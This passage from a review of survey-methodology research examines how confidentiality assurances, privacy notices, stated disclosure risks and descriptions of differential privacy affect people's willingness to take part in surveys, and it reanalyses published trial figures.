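Among people who were more likely to have a debt in collection, the long version lowered the response rate from 15.1% to 12.9% (p = 0.03). Among everyone else, the rate was 31.1% with the long version and 29.1% with the short one, a difference that could easily be chance. The fair way to test whether the two groups reacted differently is to compare these two effects, and on the published figures the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.06. It makes sense that a list of agencies that may see the data would worry people in financial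 trouble most, so this is a reasonable hypothesis for another trial.

Other evidence on length is mixed. In one of the trials that Edwards and colleagues collected, with 1,250 people, a brief email invitation did far better than a detailed one (odds ratio 3.26). A postal trial with 500 people found no clear difference between short and long covering letters. Eleven trials with almost 20,000 people found that, on average, enclosing a brochure about the study had no effect on response (0.97, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.13). So if a data-protection leaflet puts people off, the cause is more likely to be its subject than the extra paper. For web surveys, Meidert and colleagues suggest a concise notice on the first screen with a link to the details.

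The table below gives the main results as odds ratios. They are calculated from the published counts and percentages, so they are approximate, and the one for Singer's trial assumes groups of equal size. A value above 1 means the first group in the comparison had the higher response rate.

| Trial | Comparison | Response | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murdoch and colleagues | Separate postcard, against coded questionnaire | 62.3% against 56.0% | 1.30 (0.75 to 2.24) |
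| Perneger and colleagues | Unnumbered envelope, against numbered | 35.0% against 30.3% | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.57) |
| Van der Haer and Meidert | Long notice in the email, against short | About 41% against 42% started | 0.95 (0.81 to 1.11) |
| Bucks and Couper | Long legal notice, against short | 18.9% against 19.8% | 0.94 (0.84 to 1.06) |
| Singer | Signature, against none | 64–65% against 71% | 0.74 (0.61 to 0.91) |

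People replied slightly more often when protection was better and slightly less often when notices were longer, but only the signature had an effect that chance cannot easily explain.

### Two attempts to pool the evidence

Single trials often miss small effects, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Singer, von Thurn and Miller did this for assurances in *Confidentiality assurances and response* (1995). They found no support for the general hypothesis that a stronger assurance improves survey response. When the survey asked for sensitive data, however, they found that assurances gave a small, statistically significant improvement, which remained when they controlled for other features of the experiments.

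Assurances can affect response in some surveys even if their average effect is zero. If they raised response by two percentage points in sensitive surveys and lowered it by two in harmless ones, the average across an even mix would be zero. The result for sensitive data is what we would expect if assurances reassure people. It does not show that assurances deter people from harmless surveys, because the overall result would also be weak if they had no effect there.

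Edwards and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023, with an odds ratio of 1.33 for assuring confidentiality in postal surveys. Their review covers 758 trials of ways to raise response, but this figure comes from a single trial with 25,000 people. The confidence interval is narrow because the trial was large. It reflects only chance variation within that trial, not how the effect would differ with another topic, country or sponsor. Such differences can be considerable, since results varied substantially between trials for about half the methods in the review.

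The odds ratio of 1.33 for assurances is also surprisingly large. Edwards and colleagues pooled ten postal trials, with 21,393 people, that tested the effect of including sensitive questions. The odds ratio was 0.94, which would lower a 30% response rate to only about 29%. If an assurance works by calming people's worries about such questions, it can hardly raise the rate by six points when the questions themselves lower it by one. The ten surveys may have carried assurances already, which would have hidden part of the questions' effect. Even so, the gap suggests that something other than reassurance contributed to the 1.33.

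### Where the odds ratio of 1.33 comes from

The figure probably comes from the census experiment. Edwards and colleagues include it in their references, it concerns confidentiality statements, and few trials on the subject are nearly as large. Against this, the experiment had 30,000 households, while the review has 25,000, and the experiment found no difference between its two assurances.

The design could explain both. Dillman and colleagues combined two appeals with two assurances, which makes four groups, and a group with neither would make five. If each had 5,000 households, the total would be 25,000. A sixth group, perhaps one that saw the legal statement only on the envelope, would bring it to 30,000. When a trial compares more than two versions of a method, Edwards and colleagues merge the higher levels and compare them with the lowest. Under that rule, the two assurances would count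 as one, and the comparison would be between households that got an assurance and households that did not.

The width of the confidence interval, which depends on the group sizes and the response rate, fits this reconstruction. With 5,000 households in one group and 20,000 in the other, an interval from 1.24 to 1.42 implies that either 25% to 37% or 63% to 75% of households replied. The higher range is plausible for a census form. Other designs could produce the same interval, so this does not prove the reconstruction.

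If the reconstruction is right, the figure does not isolate the effect of an assurance. All 20,000 households with an assurance also saw an appeal, and for half of them the appeal was the legal statement, which was the one element that raised completion. Suppose that 65% of households return a plain form and that assurances have no effect at all:

- The 10,000 households with an assurance and the appeal to benefits also reply at 65%.
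- The 10,000 with an assurance and the legal statement reply at about 75%, if the statement raises the odds by 1.61, as in the three trials on obligation.
- The average for the 20,000 households is then 70%.
- Compared with the plain form, that gives an odds ratio of about 1.25.

The legal statement alone could therefore account for most of the odds ratio of 1.33. Edwards and colleagues set out to include only unconfounded trials, in which the groups differ only in the method under test, and they may have chosen the groups differently. Until someone checks which groups they compared, the six-point gain that the odds ratio implies for a survey with a 30% response rate is best treated as an upper limit.

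The two syntheses therefore conflict less than they seem to. Singer, von Thurn and Miller compared stronger assurances with weaker ones across many experiments, while Edwards and colleagues compared an assurance with none in a single trial. A basic promise could help even if a stronger one adds nothing. But the evidence that a basic promise helps is weak if the legal statement produced much of the 1.33. The small gain for sensitive data is the best-supported effect, because it rests on more than one experiment.

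### Few trials include a group with no promise

Consent rules seldom allow the ideal trial, which would give some people an assurance and others none. US federal agencies generally have to print a Privacy Act statement or an equivalent, so Bucks and Couper could not leave it out. Even to vary its length, they needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal surveys. Their short version was still longer than the notices on some other federal surveys.

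The other recent trials had the same limit. In Konstanz, the short email contained a brief assurance, and everyone who followed the link saw the full notice. In Geneva, both groups got a promise that the researchers would not link answers with names. Murdoch and colleagues told all the men how they would protect their privacy. A null result in these trials means that more reassurance did not raise participation among people who already had some. It does not show how they would have responded to a request with no assurance.

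Omitting a confidentiality assurance may also have a different effect now that people expect a privacy notice. Even if an ethics committee allowed a trial in which some people received no assurance, it would measure the effect of breaking that expectation as well as the effect of the promise. The two trials of privacy notices can't settle how people react today, because their surveys went out between 2012 and 2015, before the European data protection rules of 2018 made such notices still more familiar.

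Researchers also don't usually know who saw the text they are testing. In the debt survey, the statement was on the inside of the front cover, and the postal service returned 9% of the questionnaires undelivered. Leaving those out hardly changed the result (20.8% against 21.7%). But many other people presumably threw the envelope away unopened, and Bucks and Couper could not identify them. If a third of the sample opened the questionnaire and the long version put off 3% of those, the response rate for the whole sample would fall by only one point. That is almost exactly the difference they found, and their trial was too small to distinguish it from zero.

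A trial needs about 9,400 people in each group to detect a gain of two percentage points from a response rate of 60%. Of the trials described here, only the census experiment was that large, and it used a form that people must return by law. The German experiments of 1988 to 1990 compared assurances with a plain invitation in voluntary surveys, but their samples were very small.

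## Three German experiments in which assurances lowered willingness

In West Germany in the late 1980s, a rule that would have made assurances compulsory in surveys was still a draft, so researchers could compare invitations with and without them. Hippler and colleagues ran three such experiments between March 1988 and March 1990, two with students in Mannheim and one by post in the nearby town of Viernheim. In all three, the topic was harmless and people were less willing to take part when the invitation included a detailed assurance.

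The same three researchers published an English article, *Confidentiality assurances in surveys*, in 1992. The two publications are not independent evidence, because they share at least the postal experiment. The benchmark by Li and colleagues bases its test on the English article and describes an invitation to a "Citizens' Survey" with a one-page account of the data safeguards. The Viernheim survey was called "Bürger 1988" ("Citizens 1988"), and its invitation also came with a leaflet of this kind.

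### After the census dispute

West Germany had to postpone its 1983 census because of concerns about data protection. According to the official booklet *Volkszählung 87 Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, the Federal Constitutional Court found the census questions constitutional but required parliament to add safeguards to how officials collected the data. Parliament passed a new census act in November 1985, and the census took place in 1987.

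The court also told parliament to review the state of research on methods before ordering another census. The Humanistische Union, a civil-rights organisation, reported in its article *Volkszählung und die Probleme der Begleitforschung* (1988) that the government had set aside about 3.4 million marks in the 1987 budget for such research. Supporters and critics of the census both hoped that the findings would prove them right, but none had appeared by early 1988.

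Hippler et al. thought the American experiments might not apply in this climate, because data protection had hardly been a public issue in the United States when researchers ran them. In West Germany, an assurance might address a common complaint about surveys for some people but remind others of the census dispute.

### Students in the canteen, 1988

In March 1988 an experimenter handed out a letter in the canteen of the University of Mannheim. It came from ZUMA, a survey research centre in the city, and described a planned study called "Student Life 1988". Each of the 159 students got one of three versions at random:

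- no mention of confidentiality
- one sentence promising that the survey would be anonymous
- a detailed promise of anonymity that referred to the data-protection act, with a leaflet guaranteeing that the researchers would follow all the rules

The experimenter then asked the students to fill in a one-page questionnaire on the spot and to sign up for a longer telephone survey. To sign up, they had to give their name, address, telephone number and a good time to call.

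Students agreed to both requests most often when the letter did not mention confidentiality, and less often the stronger the assurance was. The experiment measured whether students committed to taking the longer survey, not whether they took it.

The students were promised anonymity, but a telephone survey of named people is not anonymous. Those who had just read a page about anonymity were probably more likely to notice this when the form asked for their name and address, so the drop in willingness may reflect distrust of this particular promise.

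The procedure also leaves some doubt about the results. The researchers approached different numbers of students with each version because they needed a fixed number of participants for a separate study. If the experimenter kept using one version after the other groups were full, the last students to receive it may have differed from the rest, for example by coming to lunch on another day. She also made the request in person and could see who had a leaflet, so she may have asked some students more confidently than others.

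### What students expected, 1990

The researchers suspected that the assurance made students expect awkward questions. They tested this in the same canteen in March 1990, with 48 students. The experimenter first asked them to fill in a short questionnaire for a pilot study, then gave those who agreed one of the three versions, again at random. The letter now described a survey called "Student 1990", and the questionnaire asked students whether they would take part in it and what they thought it would be like.

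Because the students agreed to answer before they saw any assurance, the assurance could not change who answered.

Students who got the leaflet expected the survey to be more unpleasant than the other students did. Hippler et al. report *t* statistics, which divide the difference between two averages by its standard error. The table converts these into standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary, on the assumption that 16 students got each version.

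| Students with the leaflet expected | *t* | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| more questions they would not like to answer | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| more very personal questions | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| more threatening questions overall | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| a higher risk of their data falling into the wrong hands | 2.6 | 0.8 |

All four differences are large and statistically significant, but in a study this small, any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations would have missed significance. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, so the true differences are probably smaller.

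The students' expectations about the questions are the best evidence for the argument that readers take an unrequested promise as a sign of sensitive content. If the leaflet had only reminded students of privacy, they would have worried more about their data but had no reason to expect more personal questions. The leaflet also failed to reassure them about their data, which was its purpose.

However, the students said whether they would take part before they described their expectations, so some may have rated the survey as threatening to justify a refusal. Asking students who were holding a leaflet on data protection whether the survey would be intrusive may also have suggested to them that it might be.

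Fewer students were willing to take part with the leaflet than with no assurance, but the gap was much smaller than in 1988. Hippler et al. attribute the smaller gap to the weaker commitment, since students only had to say what they would do, without signing anything. The one-sentence promise did not reduce willingness, and students who read it had much the same expectations as those who got no promise. In 1988, willingness had fallen with each step up in the assurance. The evidence against a short promise is therefore weaker than the evidence against a leaflet.

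### Citizens of Viernheim

Students might be unusually alert to data protection, so the researchers also tested the general population. In June 1988 they wrote to 198 people of voting age, drawn at random from Viernheim's register of residents. The letter described "Bürger 1988" in general terms and asked them to say on an enclosed postcard whether they would take part. Half the letters also included the leaflet and a detailed promise of confidentiality and anonymity.

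People who did not answer within a week got a reminder. In the third week the researchers wrote again, and the assurance group received the promise and leaflet a second time. After five weeks the researchers telephoned everyone who had still not replied and asked them to take part or explain why not. They then posted the questionnaire to those who had agreed and sent no further reminders.

The register was two years old, and many of the people on it had moved or died.

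| | No assurance | Assurance and leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 99 | 99 |
| Moved away or died | 24 | 25 |
| Could not be reached by telephone | 13 | 11 |
| Remaining | 62 | 63 |
| Agreed to take part | 26 (41.9%) | 14 (22.2%) |
| Returned the questionnaire | 16 (25.8%) | 12 (19.0%) |

The difference in agreement is about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 36). This calculation leaves out people whom the researchers could not reach by telephone, which may inflate the agreement rates in both groups, since these people had received a letter and presumably had not answered it. Counting them as refusals lowers the rates to 34.7% and 18.9%, and the difference is still significant (p = 0.03).

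The reasons people gave for refusing do not show why the leaflet put them off. Only about 20% of the reasons concerned data protection or privacy, and people who got the leaflet gave these reasons no more often than people who did not. This fits better with the idea that the leaflet made people expect unpleasant questions than with the idea that it made them worry about their data, but people who refuse surveys may simply give the most convenient excuse.

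### Agreeing and returning

Of the people who had agreed without an assurance, 61.5% returned the questionnaire. Among those who had agreed despite the leaflet, the share was 85.7%. Hippler et al. offer three explanations:

- The leaflet had discouraged everyone except very cooperative people, who then kept their word.
- It made the study seem more important, so people were less likely to forget the questionnaire.
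- People expected sensitive questions and were pleasantly surprised to find few of them.

The data cannot separate these explanations, but selection alone could account for the pattern. The leaflet group produced 12 fewer agreements but only four fewer questionnaires, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, about two thirds of the lost agreements would not have led to a questionnaire. The gap in follow-through could also be partly due to chance (p = 0.11), because only 40 people had agreed.

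Hippler et al. call the difference in final returns marginally significant, with a chi-square of 3.3. Chi-square measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if the assurance made no difference. In this kind of comparison, it has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The published counts do not produce that figure. The calculation is short:

1. In the two groups together, 28 of 125 people returned the questionnaire, which is 22.4%.
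2. If the assurance made no difference, we would expect 13.9 returns from the 62 people without it and 14.1 from the 63 people with it.
3. The actual numbers were 16 and 12, so each differs from the expected number by about 2.1. The numbers of people who did not return the questionnaire (46 and 51, against an expected 48.1 and 48.9) differ by the same amount.
4. Chi-square is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the expected number: 4.46/13.9 + 4.46/14.1 + 4.46/48.1 + 4.46/48.9 = 0.82.

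A chi-square of 0.82 corresponds to a p-value of 0.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The same calculation for agreement gives 5.58 (p = 0.02), so the main result holds.

Other ways of reading the counts do not give 3.3 either. Comparing returns only among people who had agreed gives 2.5, and counting the people without telephone contact as non-respondents gives 0.6. The same percentages would give 3.3 in a sample of about 500 people, four times as large. The printed value is probably a mistake, although Hippler et al. may have run a test that they did not describe.

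The corrected result does not show that the leaflet was harmless, because the confidence interval for returns runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 8. If the true loss was the 7 points observed, an experiment of this size had only about a 15% chance of detecting it. Detecting it reliably would have taken almost 600 people in each group, about ten times as many as in Viernheim.

### An invitation to an unseen survey

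A confidentiality assurance probably lowers willingness less when people can see the questions before they decide. In most postal surveys, the questionnaire comes with the letter, so someone who wonders why the researchers promise confidentiality can check that the questions are harmless. The people of Viernheim had to agree before they saw the questionnaire, and the students in 1988 had to sign up for a telephone interview. Both groups had to guess what the questions would be like, and the assurance was one of their few clues. Hippler et al. note that people can usually see the questions in a postal survey before deciding, and they planned to compare different ways of running surveys for this reason.

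The Viernheim letter also promised anonymity, although the researchers had to know people's names to telephone them and send the questionnaire. As in the canteen, some people may have reacted to the contradiction. A letter that promised only confidentiality could have done better.

The Viernheim experiment had no group that received a promise without a leaflet, so it cannot show whether people objected to the wording of the letter, the extra sheet or the legal subject matter. The results for the short promise come only from students.

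Hippler et al. acknowledge that their results need replication with larger samples from the general population. The results come from two neighbouring towns at a time when data protection was a political issue. They had planned to compare the quality of the answers from Viernheim but dropped the comparison because so few questionnaires came back, so the results do not show whether the people who replied despite the leaflet answered more frankly.

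### The nearest thing to a replication

No published experiment appears to have repeated the Viernheim design on a larger scale. The closest test is the Konstanz experiment with long and short privacy notices. Van der Haer and Meidert started from the same argument and expected the long notice to make students suspect that the questions would be sensitive. They note that nobody had confirmed the negative effect in a web survey, and their own result was null.

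The Konstanz experiment had no group without a promise, but the 1990 experiment suggests that a detailed promise lowers willingness and a single sentence does not. If so, comparing long and short promises should still show most of the loss. The Konstanz data are hard to reconcile with a loss of more than about five points, whereas agreement in Viernheim fell by 20.

Several things could explain the difference. An email notice is easier to skip than a leaflet, privacy notices were more familiar by 2012, and clicking a link commits people to less than signing a form or returning a postcard. The Viernheim estimate may also have been too high. Later postal experiments by Couper and colleagues tested what people do when they learn about specific risks, rather than whether a promise puts them off.

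### The advice to say less

Hippler et al. concluded that researchers should offer an assurance only if the topic is so sensitive that people will worry anyway, or if respondents ask for one. In their view, researchers should obey data-protection law but not bring it up without a reason. They opposed making assurances compulsory because it would reduce response rates and mislead respondents into expecting sensitive questions that the survey did not contain.

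The argument that information about data protection can mislead people is unusual, because the case for informed consent assumes that more information leaves people better informed. The 1990 experiment gives this argument some support, since students who had read more about data protection had a less accurate idea of a survey about student life. But a researcher could also correct that impression by describing the questions or enclosing them, so that people would know both what the survey asks and what will happen to their answers.

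The advice on sensitive topics rests on the American studies, since the three experiments did not include any such topics. *Confidentiality assurances and response* later found a small gain for sensitive data, which fits this advice. The advice on harmless topics rests on stated agreement in small samples. It also came from survey researchers commenting on pending legislation, who had an interest in the outcome and openly argued that compulsory information would harm their field.

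In 2016, Meidert and colleagues instead judged the evidence to be mixed. They thought that people's general worries about data collection, or about the institution running the survey, reduce participation more than privacy notices do, and they saw no reason in the research to avoid detailed information. The Viernheim agreement rates do give some reason for caution, but the return rates and the Konstanz experiment give much less.

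For a harmless survey, the German results support limiting the confidentiality promise to one sentence more strongly than they support omitting it. The 1990 experiment found no harm from a single sentence, while the detailed assurance with a leaflet did worst each time. Where the law requires a longer text, researchers can at least send the questionnaire with it, so that nobody has to guess the questions.

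## Experiments that state the risk and harm of disclosure

Confidentiality assurances seldom mention the disclosure risk, which is the probability that somebody will identify a respondent anyway, for instance by matching an unnamed record in a published data file with a record that includes a name. Couper and colleagues expected this risk to be tiny, and thought that stating it would both satisfy the rules on informed consent and reassure people. After five experiments they called that idea naive, partly because the risk is very hard to estimate and partly because people took little notice of it.

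### Fictional invitations

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short descriptions of made-up situations. Researchers write one basic text and vary a few details at random. In these experiments, participants imagined that the situation was real and rated how likely they would be to take part in a survey, from 0 (not at all likely) to 10 (very likely).

In one vignette by Couper and colleagues, readers imagine that they have cheated on their partner and that an interviewer comes to the door to ask about sexual behaviour and sexually transmitted diseases. She promises that "the information you provide is confidential", then adds that there is a one in ten chance that someone will connect the reader's name with the answers. The vignette ends with a warning that the relationship might break up if the partner finds out.

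Readers have to be able to picture the scenario. *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025), an experiment on privacy protection for written texts, used a committee vote on draft scenarios to find two that were relevant, plausible and easy to understand.

### What a stated risk costs

The first two experiments by Couper and colleagues took place in a laboratory, and only near-certain disclosure made people less willing to take part. The third, published in 2008, presented eight vignettes to each of 3,672 web participants, pairing each of four levels of risk once with a sensitive topic and once with a harmless one. The stated risk made no significant difference to willingness on the first vignette, which is the closest to a real invitation. Sensitive topics lowered willingness. General attitudes to privacy and to survey organisations also mattered,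 as did people's own sense of how risky or worthwhile the survey would be.

Couper et al. suspected that people disregard a risk when nobody tells them what might follow from it. In their next web experiment, every vignette that gave a risk also named a harm. For a survey on personal finances, the harm was a fine after the tax authorities discovered cheating. For harmless topics, it was mild, such as friends' surprise at how much television the person watched, or extra junk mail. The vignettes gave the risk as one in ten, one in a million or no chance, or did not mention it. They also varied the payment ($10 or $50) and whether the request came by post or from an interviewer at the door. Before reading the vignettes, half the participants answered a few questions about privacy and the other half answered questions about computer use.

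The analysis covers the 4,603 participants who said afterwards that they had noticed differences between the vignettes. All of them belonged to an online panel, and only 2.9% of the panel members who got an invitation completed the study. Their average willingness therefore says little about the general public, but the comparisons between versions are still fair within this group. On the first vignette, the results were:

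- A postal survey on leisure or work, with a $10 payment and no mention of risk, got a rating of about 8.0.
- A sensitive topic lowered the rating by 2.7 points, to 5.3.
- A one-in-ten risk with its harm lowered the rating by 0.3 points for a harmless topic, which could be chance, and by nearly 0.6 points for a sensitive one.
- Answering questions about privacy beforehand lowered it by 0.4 points.
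- A payment of $50 instead of $10 raised it by 0.3 points.

Averaged over both kinds of topic and both sets of opening questions, the one-in-ten risk cost nearly 0.6 points, about a fifth of the effect of the topic. (This average and the 0.6 for sensitive topics are calculated from the published coefficients.)

Telling people that there was no chance of disclosure, the strongest promise a researcher could honestly make, barely increased their willingness to take part compared with not mentioning risk. The vignettes then named a harm, which may have cancelled some of the benefit, but the result fits the randomised trials in which extra reassurance had little effect on people who had already been given some.

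The effect of the privacy questions supports leverage-saliency theory. The questions contained no information about the surveys but still made people less willing to take part, presumably because privacy was on their minds. Couper and colleagues had expected the questions to make people react more strongly to the stated risk, but this did not happen.

### Reading one invitation or eight

In the 2008 experiment, the stated risk had a significant effect only when the analysis included all eight ratings from each person. Couper et al. think this happened because people could compare the vignettes. Someone who reads a single invitation that mentions a one-in-a-million risk cannot judge whether that is high for a survey, but can after reading others that mention a one-in-ten risk or none. Participants who notice that the risk keeps changing may also guess that the researchers are interested in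 it and adjust their ratings. Real invitations arrive one at a time, so Couper et al. treat the first vignette as the stricter test.

The other reason is statistical. Eight ratings per person give far more data, and comparing ratings within each person removes differences between generally willing and generally unwilling people. In the second web experiment, this seems to have mattered more than respondents' own comparison of the vignettes. When the analysis covered all eight vignettes, the drop in willingness caused by a one-in-ten risk grew from 0.3 to 0.5 points for harmless topics, but the average drop over all topics hardly changed (0.56 and 0.63). The standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty, fell from 0.24 to 0.07 for the main risk estimate. A larger test statistic therefore does not always mean a larger effect.

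Researchers can keep people from comparing vignettes by giving each person only one, but they then need many more people. *Incentives and Trust Are the Main Drivers of Recruiting Participants* did this with invitations to health surveys in six African countries. The 32 versions varied the topic, payment and sponsor, and the researchers aimed for 1,500 interviews in each country.

### The same risks in real letters

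To test whether real invitations worked in the same way, Couper and colleagues posted a 12-page questionnaire and $2 in cash to a purchased national sample of 8,000 names and addresses in June 2008. Each questionnaire was about sexual behaviour, money, leisure or work. The covering letter gave a disclosure risk of one in ten or one in a million, with or without a list of possible harms, or mentioned neither risk nor harm. The four topics and five versions of the risk and harm wording made 20 different letters. They left out the promise of no risk because nobody can guarantee that in a real survey.

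The stated risks were invented, so in December the researchers wrote again to explain the experiment and to assure people that their answers were confidential.

The letters reached 6,723 people, and 1,903 of them returned a usable questionnaire. The table groups sex and money as sensitive topics and leisure and work as harmless ones.

| Covering letter | Sensitive topics | Harmless topics | All topics |
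|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten risk, with harms | 16.0% | 31.8% | 24.0% |
| One-in-ten risk only | 23.2% | 40.6% | 31.9% |
| One-in-a-million risk, with harms | 19.5% | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| One-in-a-million risk only | 21.1% | 38.2% | 29.9% |
| No mention of risk or harm | 21.2% | 36.0% | 28.6% |

The topic mattered most, as it had in the vignettes. The return rate was 41.0% for leisure and 18.2% for money. Some people who had not replied sent back a postcard giving their reasons. Of those who had been asked about sex or money, 33% ticked "topic too sensitive", compared with 7% of those asked about leisure or work. Only 7.1% of the people who got this postcard returned it, so the reasons may not be typical.

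Couper et al. found that letters listing harms lowered returns by about 4.6 percentage points compared with letters that gave only a risk (p = 0.0002). The level of risk made no significant difference (p = 0.19).

However, listing the harms lowered returns mainly when the stated chance of disclosure was high. It lowered them by 7.9 points at a risk of one in ten and by 1.2 points at one in a million. The difference between these two effects has a p-value of about 0.006, calculated here from the published rates. With a one-in-a-million risk, a letter that listed harms did as well as a letter that mentioned neither risk nor harms. People therefore seem to have taken the risk into account once they knew what could happen, as benefit-cost theory predicts. Couper and colleagues did not report this comparison, and it was chosen here after the results were known, so another experiment would have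 to confirm it.

The results also fit the theory less well on the severity of harm. If people weigh the harm itself, a broken relationship should deter them more than junk mail. Yet when the risk was one in ten, listing the harms lowered returns by 9.9 points for leisure and 9.4 for sex, and the effect of the risk and harm statements did not differ significantly between topics. Any list of possible harms may make a survey look alarming. Hippler and colleagues similarly argue that readers draw conclusions from what researchers choose to mention.

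Stating a one-in-ten risk on its own produced the highest return rate, 31.9%, compared with 28.6% for letters that didn't mention risk. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and a substantial risk seems unlikely to attract people. Many recipients may not have read that far or may not have cared whether anyone could identify them. The statements about risk and harm also had no effect on item nonresponse.

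Couper and colleagues concluded that consent statements should not include estimates of disclosure risk, because real surveys rarely state the possible harms, and without that information the estimates did not help people decide whether to take part. *Communicating disclosure risk in informed consent statements*, the last study in the series, tested descriptions of risk that a real survey might use. The wording had little effect on people's stated willingness to take part, but it changed how risky and how beneficial they thought the survey was. Participants had evidently read the text, so inattention does not explain why their willingness stayed about the same.

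### Describing technical safeguards

Some organisations now protect data with differential privacy, which limits disclosure risk mathematically. It adds random noise to data or results so that the output is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data was included.

Suppose 20 employees criticise their manager in a staff survey, and the manager already knows about 19 of them. An exact total would reveal that there is another critic. With random noise added, the published total might be 18 or 23, so the manager cannot be sure there is another. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. At that setting, a common method moves a simple count up or down by 2 on average. A smaller ε gives better privacy but less accurate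 results, because it adds more noise.

An organisation can add the noise when it publishes results (the central model), but it still holds everyone's real answers, which hackers could steal. Alternatively, each person's device can add noise before the data leave it (the local model), so the organisation never has the real answers. The US Census Bureau used the central model for the 2020 census.

Recent experiments on explaining these safeguards mostly ask people to share medical records or app data, which is a bigger request than answering a survey. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, asked online workers to imagine that they had installed a health app and to decide whether its server could use their answers to 14 questions, half of them on sensitive topics such as drug use or income.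 Compared with a text about the benefits of sharing, descriptions of differential privacy raised sharing for the sensitive questions but not overall. This matches the small gain from confidentiality assurances in surveys that ask for sensitive data.

This result is weaker because Xiong and colleagues left out people who could not identify the technique in a check question, and only the groups that had read about differential privacy got that question. Those who remained in these groups may have been more attentive than the people in the comparison groups. In a later experiment, the descriptions explained the consequences of the technique, including whether people had to trust the company with their real data. People refused to let the app use their data at all in 13.6% of answers about the central model, compared with 10.9% for the local model. They could tell stronger from weaker protection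 once the text made the consequences clear.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and academic publications, and wrote six short versions to represent them. About 1,200 people imagined being asked for their medical records or salary. None of the six versions made readers significantly more willing to share than people who had read nothing about privacy protection. The odds ratios ranged from 0.94 to 1.48, and only about 170 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain.

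The descriptions did lead people to expect better protection, for example against hackers. That makes the null result puzzling, because expectations about leaks did affect willingness to share in another survey by Cummings and colleagues. Participants in that survey chose the kinds of leak they wanted to know more about, then learned that the risk of each was zero, about the same as the risk of someone breaking into their bank account in the next year, or higher. Among people worried about hackers, the odds of sharing were almost three times as high with no risk as with the highest risk (odds ratio 2.97, 95% confidence interval 1.98 to 4.49). Cummings et al. suggest that a general description often addresses leaks that a particular reader does not care about.

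These participants reacted far more to stated risk than the people who received the letters from Couper and colleagues. The design probably explains much of the difference. Unlike an ordinary survey invitation, it had participants pick out their own worries and then addressed them, so privacy was already on their minds. The comparison with a bank account may be easier to grasp than a one-in-a-million chance. Participants were also handing over records that could hurt them if leaked.

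Giving people figures may help in some cases. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) told participants how many out of 100 possible reports would lead someone such as their manager to guess their answer, both if they shared their data and if they did not. In this survey of 963 people, participants were much more willing to share when they were given information about ε, which sets the strength of the protection, than when they were given a standard explanation that left it out. Their willingness fell as the protection became weaker. In *To share or not to share* (2023), which concerned data for language software, refusals also rose with ε, and they rose faster when the planned data set was smaller. Participants in this experiment were more protective of language data than of medical data, so researchers cannot assume they know which topics their respondents will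 find sensitive.

*Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) compared eight explanations of the same technique among 698 people who imagined a request for their medical records. None of the explanations had a significant effect on sharing. People were more likely to share under the local model than under the central model (odds ratio 1.46, interval 1.07 to 2.00), a difference that would raise a sharing rate of 40% to about 49%. Every participant read about some form of protection, so the experiment cannot show whether mentioning protection helps. The groups were also small, with fewer than 90 people per explanation.

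Different comparisons can explain why this experiment's results conflict with those of the earlier one, which found a benefit from giving the odds. The earlier experiment added information about the size of the risk, while this one mostly rearranged information about who could see the data. The same five researchers ran both, so a difference between teams cannot explain the conflict. The clearest explanations were tables listing who could still see a person's records. People understood these better than the text-only explanations but were no more willing to share. Smart and colleagues do not count this as a failure, since someone who fears a court order should refuse once they understand that the central model does not protect against one.

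When participants explained their decisions, 242 wrote that sharing was too risky or that their records were too private, and 88 distrusted the organisation or the protection. One wrote, "Companies say that your information is secure all the time". Explaining noise better can do little to answer that objection.

### Stated willingness against behaviour

Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, compared people's vignette answers with their later behavior. In May 2022, 1,000 members of a Hungarian online panel rated, from 0 to 10, their willingness to give researchers their social media data in 12 hypothetical projects. About nine months later, the researchers invited them to take part in a real project of this kind. Of the 769 people who were still on the panel and had the necessary accounts, 62% consented and 21% donated their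 data. Among those who had given the highest rating, 34.7% donated, compared with 7.7% of those who had given the lowest. The correlation between rating and donation was moderate (0.28).

Downloading and uploading personal files is harder than filling in a questionnaire, and 24% of the invited people gave up during the upload. The gap between what people say they will do and what they do may be smaller for ordinary surveys. It was still large in the German postal experiment, where a leaflet appeared to reduce participation by 20 percentage points judging by what people said, but by 7 judging by what they did.

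Privacy concerns and education also affected stated willingness and donation differently. Worries about companies collecting personal data lowered stated willingness by 13 percentage points for each step on the scale, but donation by only 7. Education had no significant effect on stated willingness, but donation ranged from under 10% among the least educated to over 30% among university graduates. The privacy effect may be smaller for donation partly because few people donated, which left less room for a fall. Still, vignettes may exaggerate how much privacy matters, which is a serious problem for experiments on assurances.

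Kmetty and Stefkovics did not test whether changing a detail of the invitation has the same effect in a vignette as in a real survey. Couper and colleagues came closer, using the same topics and similar risks in both settings. In both, the topic mattered much more than the risk, and a high risk combined with a harm put people off. But the vignette ratings were not a good guide to return rates. Harmless topics had an average rating of about 8 out of 10, while only 37% of people returned a questionnaire on a harmless topic, although the payment and the people differed between the two settings.

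Vignettes are therefore most useful for finding large effects and for ranking the features of an invitation. They are less reliable for small effects, such as a gain of two or three points from an assurance, because participants read every line with some care, while many recipients of a real letter skim it or throw it away. Simulated respondents do the same kind of task in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, so a model that reproduced human answers perfectly would also reproduce the gap between what people say and what they do.

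## What people say about assurances, and what census records show

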